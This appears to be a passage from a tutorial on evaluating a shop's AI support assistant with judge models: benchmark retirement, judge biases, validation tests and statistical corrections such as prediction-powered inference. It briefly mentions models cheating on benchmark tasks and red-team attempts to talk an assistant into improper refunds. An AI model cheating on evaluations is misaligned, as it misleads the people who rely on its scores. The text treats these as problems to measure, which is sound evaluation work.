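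Reports should give the pass rate and the honest-solve rate separately. If the new version passes 252 of 300 tasks and auditors find that it cheated on 15 of those, the shop should report that it passed 84% and solved 79% honestly. The shop should also report how many failed tasks involved an attempt to cheat and how many traces the auditors examined. A single corrected score would hide the difference between a model that rarely cheats and one that cheats often but solves many tasks honestly.

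The shop should also decide in advance when it will retire a benchmark, since otherwise people will be tempted to keep one on which their model scores well. One good reason is saturation, which the shop should measure against the highest score a perfect assistant could get given the remaining faults in the answer key. There is also good reason to retire a benchmark if a model's answers include details of the task that the questions don't contain, if an audit finds that most remaining failures are due to faulty questions, or if scores keep rising when human grades of the same answers don't. SWE-bench Verified met at least two of these conditions by the time OpenAI dropped it, 18 months after its release.

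Retired questions can still help catch regressions, even when they no longer distinguish good versions from better ones. If a new version fails a refund question that every version has passed for the past year, an engineer should find out why before the release.

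## Testing a judge model before relying on it

A judge model can grade qualities that no exact checker covers, such as whether the assistant explained a refund clearly. How well it grades them depends on how the engineers set it up. They should settle the design before they test it, because changing the prompt afterwards may change the errors the judge makes.

### Design choices

A judge can score answers one at a time or compare two answers and pick the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which comparisons were often less noisy than scores and closer to human preferences. Comparisons work well for choosing between the old and new versions of the assistant, but they can't show whether either version is good enough for customers. For that, the shop needs pass-or-fail verdicts on single answers.

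Many public rankings compare every model with one fixed reference model, which works badly if the reference is so strong that all the candidates lose. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. They ranked the models by their wins against a single reference, using ten references in turn. These rankings correlated with the site's official ranking at only 0.40 to 0.58. Some of that mismatch is noise, since each ranking used only a fraction of the votes. Still, the shop would do better to compare the new version directly with the old one.

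The evidence a judge receives can matter more than the choice of model. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, gave three judges claims that people had checked against source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the documents scored well above the best one without them.

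The judge doesn't need every document in full. In another of their tests, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that they found with the full source. The shop could therefore give the judge the order record and the relevant clauses of the returns policy instead of the whole staff handbook.

A reference answer helps when a question has only one correct answer, such as a delivery date. But when Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct reference summary as well as the news article, the judges lost 82% of the precision they had gained from seeing the article. Precision is the share of a judge's complaints that point to a real fault. The judges may have penalised good summaries for differing from the reference. The shop should give its judge the correct facts but not a model reply, because there are many good ways to tell a customer that a parcel is late.

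A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge follows it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges rate answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The criterion scores left between 26% and about 90% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained. Scores on most criteria also correlated above 0.93 with each other, so the judges were barely distinguishing between them. The judges were fairly weak by current standards, but the check is easy to repeat. The shop could ask for a separate verdict on each criterion and combine them by a fixed rule, such as failing any answer that is false or breaks policy. It could then check that a correct but rude answer fails on tone and passes on accuracy.

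*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) finds that a shared rubric can inflate agreement between judge models, so the shop needs to compare its judge's verdicts with people's.

### What became of the 80% figure

The best-known comparison between a judge model and people used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with pairs of chatbot answers and human verdicts on which is better, published by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, according to *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026). That result helped make judge models a standard tool, and raw agreement is still the usual way to justify using one.

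In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested how informative this figure is. They ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. The judges ranged from GPT-4o to models new in spring 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | What the correct verdict reflects | Pairs | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Average gap |
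|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | People's preferences | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | Which answer the benchmark marks as better | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but that can't be the whole explanation. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third. For a judge with 85% agreement, chance correction alone would give

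κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

The best judge had a kappa of 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, the pairs people found too close to call. Following Zheng and colleagues, the researchers calculated raw agreement only on pairs where people had a preference, whereas kappa seems to cover all the pairs. Working backwards, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67% with ties included. Soumik counted ties on a sample from MT-Bench, and five judges with a simple prompt agreed with people on 58% to 66% of pairs. So about half of the gap seems to come from the treatment of ties and half from the correction for chance. An evaluator who reads that a judge "agrees with people 85% of the time" needs to know whether that figure includes ties.

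The ranking of judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 came 17th and 5th. Judges score so similarly on MT-Bench that a tiny difference in kappa can move one several places. The benchmarks also measure different things, so a judge that predicts well which answer people like may be bad at spotting a mathematical error. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

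### Repeatable but biased

Repeatability is weak evidence of a judge's quality, because a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues found a milder position bias in Qwen 3 8B. Its verdicts were the most repeatable of all on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 between repeated runs. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar problem. Its reliability was 0.988, but it changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 22% of JudgeBench pairs.

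The study measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. It was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This measure can miss verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs after a swap. Some of those changes were noise, since its verdicts were also among the least repeatable, but the shop would want to know about them whatever the cause.

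Soumik found almost no position bias (at most 0.04) in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. That test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Position probably matters more when the answers differ and neither is clearly better, so the shop should test for it on real pairs.

Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a minimum validation protocol:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
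2. Show the judge each pair in both orders, and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times with its randomness setting at zero, making sure the software doesn't reuse stored responses.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If its reliability between runs exceeds 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

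These steps take little work and would catch many bad judges. But a judge could pass them all and still be useless to the shop, because public benchmarks don't contain the shop's returns policy or its customers' questions. The study also used a single prompt format and turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where possible, so judges may perform differently in normal use.

### Close pairs and unfamiliar answers

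Developers mostly use judges to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one assistant, yet they often validate judges on systems of very different quality. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch by comparing rankings from automatic evaluators with Chatbot Arena's human ranking as of May 2024, using Kendall's tau. For AlpacaEval 2.0 with its length correction, tau was 0.869 across all the models but 0.196 among models whose AlpacaEval scores differed by less than two points, a typical improvement in research papers.

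Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.869 means that AlpacaEval and the public agreed on the order of about 93% of pairs. At 0.196 they agreed on about 60%, only a little better than chance. The tau for Arena-Hard, another popular evaluator, fell from 0.773 to 0.207. Part of the drop is due to uncertainty in the human ranking of similar models. The models are old by now, but newer judges will have the same difficulty whenever they compare systems that are similar in quality.

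Correlations between rankings can also hide errors on individual answers, so *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends measuring agreement on individual labels too. This matters if the shop will use the judge's verdicts to choose which conversations an employee reviews.

Judges may also fail on answers unlike those in their validation set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a model has complied with a harmful request. Researchers test a model's safeguards by attacking it with many such requests and counting how often a judge flags the response as harmful. The study collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four specialised safety judges averaged only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless"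 barely helped one judge examined in detail.

The sample was unusually hard. People labelled only responses that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that most judges recognise easily. The four judges were also older, specialised models, so the result doesn't show that current general-purpose judges are no better than chance. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful, so a judge's flags can be badly misleading.

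False flags accumulate when testers make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and the shop's testers try 100 times to talk the assistant into an improper refund. Even if the assistant refuses every time, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports one comparison in which the attack with the highest success rate according to the judge had the lowest after the researchers allowed for false flags. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. The shop should also have an employee read the flagged answers before it concludes that the assistant is unsafe.

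### Length, formatting and family

Studies disagree about how much length bias judge models have. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the verdict for any judge (at most 0.01). Soumik built 50 pairs of answers, one a padded copy of the other that was nearly three times as long but added no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

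All five of those judges were also in the other study, so the difference comes from the test. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may be better or worse for many reasons, which can hide a preference for padding. Comparing an answer with a padded copy of itself isolates that preference. Soumik also showed the judges complete answers next to shortened ones, and they chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful. None of Soumik's remedies reduced length bias in every judge. The most practical response is to test candidate judges with padded copies and choose one that doesn't favour them.

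Formatting had a larger effect. When two answers had the same content but one used headings and bullet points, four of the five judges favoured the formatted one by 40 to 76 points, and GPT-4o favoured it by 10. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, but two people who saw 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias from 76 to 60 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 in Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same format before judging, which should work better because it removes the difference, but the study did not test this. If customers will see the formatting, employees can judge it separately.

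Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model family. Its size varies by judge, and Soumik notes that judges didn't always favour their own family. But Goel and colleagues found that a Qwen judge overrated a smaller Qwen model enough to rank it above a better Llama model. The usual remedy is to use a judge from another family, but this helps only somewhat.

The shop can measure how much the judge favours its own model family by having employees and the judge grade the same answers from two assistants, one of them from that family. If the judge's pass rate is 9 points higher than the employees' for the assistant from its own family and 2 points higher for the other, it favours its own family by about 7 points.

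### Skewed examples and ageing judges

Engineers often put a few graded examples in a judge's prompt, and the mix of accepted and rejected examples can skew its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge 200 answers to questions about videos, and varied only the examples. With three accepted examples and one rejected, the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers, while people accepted 56.5%. With equal numbers of each, its acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of people's. With one accepted example and three rejected, its rate was also close to people's, at 58.0%. The pattern was the same for a second set of 200 answers, where the judge accepted 83.0% when given mostly accepted examples, while people accepted 63.5%.

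The cause is less certain than it looks from the numbers, because the researchers had only one set of examples made up mostly of acceptances, and that set also had a different mix of questions. But balancing the examples takes no extra effort, and it kept this judge's acceptance rate close to people's in both collections. They also recommend averaging over several sets of examples.

A matching acceptance rate isn't enough reason to trust a judge. With mostly rejected examples, the judge wrongly accepted 33 of the first 200 answers and wrongly rejected 30. These errors nearly cancelled out in the acceptance rate, even though almost a third of the verdicts were wrong.

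Some developers fine-tune a judge by training it further on graded answers, but such a judge can go out of date as the models it grades improve. Singh and colleagues trained three models in three different ways to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, using solutions from older, weaker models. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on solutions from newer, stronger models.

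Mistakes by stronger models may be harder to spot, which would explain only part of the loss. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on solutions from the stronger models instead, accuracy on those solutions rose by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer solutions also helped, and sometimes worked as well as retraining from scratch. Most of the judges did worse on problems they had not seen in training, by up to 10 points, so the shop should test a fine-tuned judge on both questions and answers that were not in its training data.

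### Which remedies work

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a simple prompt as the baseline. The table shows agreement with the correct verdict for four of them. The first figure in each cell is for 400 pairs from MT-Bench, and the second is for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | Simple prompt | Both orders | Step-by-step reasoning | Both orders, reasoning and a rubric |
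|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0%, 74.0% | 58.8%, 70.0% | 65.2%, 87.0% | 69.5%, 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5%, 80.0% | 68.2%, 78.5% | 65.5%, 83.0% | 71.0%, 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0%, 83.5% | 66.7%, 76.0% | 66.2%, 83.5% | 65.5%, 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0%, 73.4% | 66.5%, 62.3% | 65.4%, 76.4% | 65.7%, 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0%, 66.5% | 68.0%, 60.0% | 66.0%, 70.5% | 69.5%, 53.5% |

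Step-by-step reasoning is the safest choice because it never lowered agreement on either benchmark, although many of the gains were small enough to be chance. The full combination greatly raised agreement on MT-Bench for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave Flash the highest agreement of all on that benchmark, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. But it lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points.

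Judging each pair in both orders lowered accuracy on LLMBar because Soumik recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed after the swap, and a tie is always wrong on LLMBar. The shop can avoid this by treating conflicting verdicts as a missing verdict and sending the pair to an employee. Swapping the order is also useful as a test, even if the shop later runs the judge in a single random order to save money.

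### A test plan for the shop

Suppose the shop wants a judge model to compare the old and new versions of its assistant. The engineers write the judge's prompt and tune it on a small set of graded answers. They then freeze the prompt and the model version, and leave the rest of the test to someone who didn't do the tuning.

That person draws 240 recent customer questions and collects both versions' answers to each, which gives close pairs because the versions are similar. Three employees judge each pair without knowing which version wrote which answer, and they may call a tie. The judge model sees each pair in both orders, three times per order. At five minutes each, the employees' 720 judgements would take 60 hours. The judge model's 1,440 would cost about $24, at 1.7 cents each. The human labels cost so much more that cutting swaps and repeats would save little.

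The shop also needs cases with known answers. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) recommends testing evaluators in situations where a perfect evaluator would always be right. An employee can create such cases by copying 60 good answers and adding one fault to each copy, such as a wrong deadline or a promised refund that isn't in the order record. The judge should choose the original every time. The employee can also make a padded copy and a reformatted copy of each of another 100 answers. When the judge compares these copies with their originals, it should mostly call ties.

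Finally, the shop can make harmless changes to the judge's prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses these changes and recommends checking that a judge is stable under them before comparing its judgements with people's. GPT-4o met the paper's standard when it graded summaries for relevance, consistency and fluency, but not for coherence.

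The shop should decide what would disqualify the judge before it sees any results. These limits are examples, and a shop with more at stake would set stricter ones:

| Test | Refuse the judge if |
|---|---|
| Agreement on 240 close pairs, with ties included | Its kappa with the employees is more than 0.10 below their kappa with one another |
| Order swap | Its verdict changes on more than 10% of pairs, or its position bias exceeds 0.05 |
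| Three repeats in each order | Its verdict changes between repeats on more than 5% of pairs |
| 60 planted faults | It misses more than 6, or more than 1 of the 10 false promises of a refund |
| 100 padded and 100 reformatted copies | It favours one kind of copy over the original, or the reverse, by more than 10 points |
| Typos, line breaks and synonyms in the prompt | Its verdict changes on more than 5% of pairs |

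The 10% limit for order swaps is realistic, but many judges would miss it. Of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested with order swaps, 10 would meet the limit on MT-Bench and only 3 would on the harder JudgeBench. Agreement between employees is a better standard than a fixed number, because even a good judge can't agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. If employees often disagree, the shop should improve the rubric before it tests any judge.

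Because the samples are small, a judge that catches all 60 planted faults could still miss up to about 5% of similar faults, and one that catches all 10 planted false promises could miss about a quarter of similar ones. The shop should therefore plant more of the faults that would do the most harm.

Suppose the judge misses 7 of the 10 false promises but meets every other limit. The engineers find that its prompt contains the conversation but not the order record. They can add the record, or leave refunds to the exact checker and use the judge only for clarity and tone. If they change the prompt, they need new planted faults and preferably new pairs, because they have seen the first set and may have tuned the judge to it.

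If the judge fails again, employees should grade the release themselves. If it passes, the shop should keep the test materials private and repeat the test whenever the judge's provider updates the model or a new version of the assistant writes noticeably differently.

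## Correcting judge scores with a small human sample

A judge model that passes these tests still makes some mistakes, and they affect the scores it gives. Suppose two systems each answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, is 0.9 for both. Its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails, is 0.9 for one system but only 0.7 for the other, whose wrong answers are more convincing. The judge's pass rate p consists of the good answers it passes plus the bad ones it lets through:

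p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Here θ is the true share of good answers, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. The two systems are equally good, but one scores 0.54 + 0.04 = 58% and the other 0.54 + 0.12 = 66%. Judging more answers would only make the gap look more certain.

Raw scores also understate real differences. If the judge's error rates stay the same, each point of change in θ changes p by only q₀ + q₁ − 1 points. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the shop's comparison on 200 answers, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.906 and a specificity of 0.625, so its J is 0.53, and a real improvement of 10 points would raise the judge's pass rate by only about 5. The judge and the employees both passed 80% of those answers, but only because the judge's two kinds of error cancel at that level, so it would score a worse assistant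 too high and a better one too low.

### Working back from the error rates

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the two systems, this gives 0.48/0.8 and 0.36/0.6, both 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models and adds a confidence interval.

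Suppose the shop runs its new version on 10,000 past questions and the judge passes 83% of the answers. With the error rates from the 200 graded answers, the corrected pass rate is 0.455/0.531, or 85.6%. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that employees graded. The standard error is 4.3 points. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited samples, such as adding one success and one failure to each error-rate estimate. With these, the shop's 95% interval runs from 77% to 95%. About 97% of the variance comes from the 200 graded answers, so running the judge on a million more conversations would barely narrow the interval.

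The mix of graded answers matters too. Lee and colleagues recommend grading about ten answers of each kind in a pilot, then dividing the budget in the ratio

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

For the shop, this rule gives 58 bad answers and 142 good ones. But it assumes that q₀ and q₁ are both close to 1, and the judge's specificity isn't. Minimising the variance directly gives 44 and 156, close to the shop's current 40 and 160. An equal split would widen the interval by about 14%. If the shop needs more bad answers, employees should find them by grading more answers at random, because choosing answers that the judge failed would make its specificity look too high.

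In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, whereas the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also used judges to rank six older chatbots on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, labelling a random tenth of the pairs in each of 100 runs. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never exactly matched the human ranking, while the corrected scores matched it in 37% of runs. But removing the bias also adds noise, and with GPT-4.1 the correction lowered the match rate from 86% to 46%. When they labelled 40% of the pairs, the correction improved GPT-4.1's rate too, from 61% to 75%.

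If the 200 graded answers come from the new version itself, the shop may do better to report only the employees' pass rate, whose standard error would be only about 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise than the human grades alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited verdicts, both rates must exceed 85% if half the answers are good, 89% if 80% are good, and 93% if 90% are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

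The formula is more attractive when the graded answers come from an earlier version, because the shop might not have to grade answers from each new version. This only works if the judge's error rates stay the same between versions.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It estimates the judge's average error directly. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Employees grade a random 200 of them and pass 74%, while the judge passes 82% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the estimate for all the answers is 80 − 8 = 72%.

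The variance of this estimate is

Var(judge's verdict)/N + Var(employee's verdict − judge's verdict)/n

where N is the number of judged answers and n is the number that employees graded. The second term is small if the two usually agree on individual answers. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 20 of the 200 answers and wrongly failed 4. The standard error is then 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the employees' grades alone.

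A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than the human grades, so a refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = employees' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on everything − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the error-rate formula fits the same pattern, with λ = 1/J, when the error rates come from the same sample. The shop's example then gives four estimates:

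| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' grades alone | 0 | 74.0% | 3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 0.75 | 72.5% | 2.3 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 72.0% | 2.4 points |
| Error-rate formula | 1.70 | 70.6% | 3.8 points |

The judge passed a slightly higher share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample was a little better than average. PPI++ adjusts for this by the amount that minimises the variance. The error-rate formula is based on the assumption that the whole 2-point difference is a real difference in quality that the judge has shrunk, so it multiplies the difference by 1/J, which gives 3.4 points. As a judge gets worse, λ in PPI++ falls towards 0 and the estimate depends more on the employees' judgements, while 1/J grows without limit.

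### When the labelled sample differs

Both methods can fail if the graded answers differ from the ones the shop wants to evaluate, but under different conditions. Suppose employees graded answers from an old version that was right 60% of the time, and the new version is right 80% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both, so it passes 66% of the old answers and 78% of the new ones. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's 6-point overestimate on the old answers and gives 72%, which is 8 points too low. The error-rate formula gives the correct 80%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

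The error-rate formula fails if the judge's error rates differ from the measured ones. In the example of the two equally good systems, suppose the shop measures specificity only on the system where it is 0.9 and uses that figure for both. The other system's corrected score is (0.66 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 70%, so the correction widens the false gap from 8 points to 10.

| | Error-rate formula | Prediction-powered inference |
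|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the graded answers and the rest | The graded answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation |
| Effect of a weak judge | Variance grows roughly as 1/J² | With PPI++, about as precise as the human grades alone |
| Graded answers from a better or worse version | Still correct if the error rates hold | Biased |
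| Judge errs differently on the new version | Biased, by more when J is low | Correct if employees grade the new version's own answers |

Fiedler tested both methods on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true result. Judges read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right option. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

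| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates from Qwen's answers, used for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with graded answers from each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same judge error rates for both models gave the wrong sign with high apparent confidence. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ got the sign right but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, so its error may be due to an unlucky draw of the labelled third.

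Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. These figures would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero. Yet sharing the error rates there put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. The shop should therefore have employees grade both versions' answers to the same random questions, and apply PPI++ to the difference between the versions. This takes more labels than reusing old error rates, but the shop would need many of those labels anyway to check whether the old rates still hold.

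### When the error rates are only bounded

Sometimes the shop knows only a range for each error rate, perhaps because it has tested the judge on a few similar assistants. Suppose specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8, sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, and the judge passes 78% of the answers. The corrected score rises with specificity and falls with sensitivity, so the extremes come from opposite ends of the ranges:

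lowest: (0.78 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 69%

highest: (0.78 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.85 − 1) = 89%

More judge verdicts would not narrow this range, and the random error in p widens it. If the judge passes 83% of another version's answers, that version's range is 78% to 97%. The ranges overlap, so the shop can't tell which version is better. If it has good reason to think the judge has the same error rates on both versions, it can divide the 5-point gap by J to get the true difference. J lies between 0.45 and 0.75, so the second version leads by 7 to 11 points, before accounting for random error. For a comparison, having equal error rates matters more than knowing them precisely.

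### Two verdicts that changed

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a free Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to standard statistical tests. In one demonstration with simulated scores, a student tries to improve an AI tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews by giving it new instructions, which make it write more plainly. A judge model scores both versions out of 25 on 60 interviews and rates the new version 0.08 points lower, with an interval for the difference from −1.15 to +0.98. The student would conclude that the instructions made no difference.

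In Arawjo's simulation, the judge agrees well with the student's grades (0.83 on a correlation-like measure), but it favours long answers and the new version writes shorter ones. The student grades both versions on 15 random interviews, and the corrected result puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true improvement built into the simulation was 1.5 points. Across 60 repetitions, the correction changed the verdict about 63% of the time, so a sample this small often won't be enough.

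The other example uses real scores for 860 student essays on four topics. Six inexpensive judges rated the essays, and their average agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. A standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After a correction based on 30 human-graded essays per topic, the difference in the judges' scores was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

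Such false findings can occur even when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement on measures such as weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a statistical test can detect even a small systematic bias when the judge's scores contain little random noise. Evaluators should therefore apply the correction even when agreement looks excellent.

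Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version and sets 15 as the minimum. Evaluators must choose the labelled items at random and must not have used them to tune the judge. With this many labels, the interval is reasonably trustworthy but usually not narrow. The correction also requires good human labels.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much human grading a judge can replace. They begin with the familiar figure of 85% agreement between a judge and people. The judge's errors on the other 15% of answers could all be in the same direction, making its score up to 15 points too high or too low. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and the judge wrongly fails 15% of all its answers, giving it a score of 65%. Another model is right 55% of the time and the judge wrongly passes 15%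 of all its answers, giving it a score of 70%. The judge agrees with people on 85% of each model's answers but ranks the worse model higher, despite a true gap of 25 points. At this level of agreement, only a true gap of more than 30 points guarantees the correct ranking.

This is a worst case, and real errors usually cancel to some extent. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random, and it ranked models almost perfectly. Agreement alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking is correct.

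A judge's errors are especially harmful when the judge is weaker than the models it compares. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets them right and 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95 because it agrees with the judge on the 80 questions both got right and the 15 both got wrong. B agrees on only 80 + 5 and scores 85. The better model scores lower because it disagrees with the judge more often when the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on yes-or-no questions, the models' ranking always reverses completely if the better models never miss a question that the judge gets right. In real data, using Llama 3 70B as the judge scrambled the ranking of the top ten models without fully reversing it. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of questions correctly on the multiple-choice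 benchmark MMLU.

Human labels can correct these errors, but the number needed remains substantial. Write s for the human verdict on an answer and t for the judge's. If judge verdicts are unlimited, the variance of the weighted estimate is

[Var(s) − 2λ × Cov(s, t) + λ² × Var(t)] / n

This is smallest at λ = Cov(s, t)/Var(t), where it equals

Var(s) × (1 − ρ²) / n

and ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts. Using n′ human labels alone gives a variance of Var(s)/n′. The two are equal when n′ = n/(1 − ρ²), so the judge makes each human label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better for pass-or-fail verdicts with random sampling, unless it uses information about the individual questions.

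They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people exactly as often as the model is right. The real judge agrees no more often than that, so even the answers it fails are at least as likely to be good as bad. Let η be the chance that an answer is good, given the judge's verdict. Since η is at least one half, the remaining variance η(1 − η) is at least (1 − η)/2, and this lower bound averages (1 − θ)/2 over all answers. The variance without the judge is θ(1 − θ), which is less than 1 − θ. At least half of the variance therefore remains, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

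For an assistant that is right about 80% of the time, the shop would need these numbers of labels for a margin of error of 3 points either way:

| ρ² | Value of each label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1.0 | 683 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 547 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 410 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 342 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 274 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 137 |

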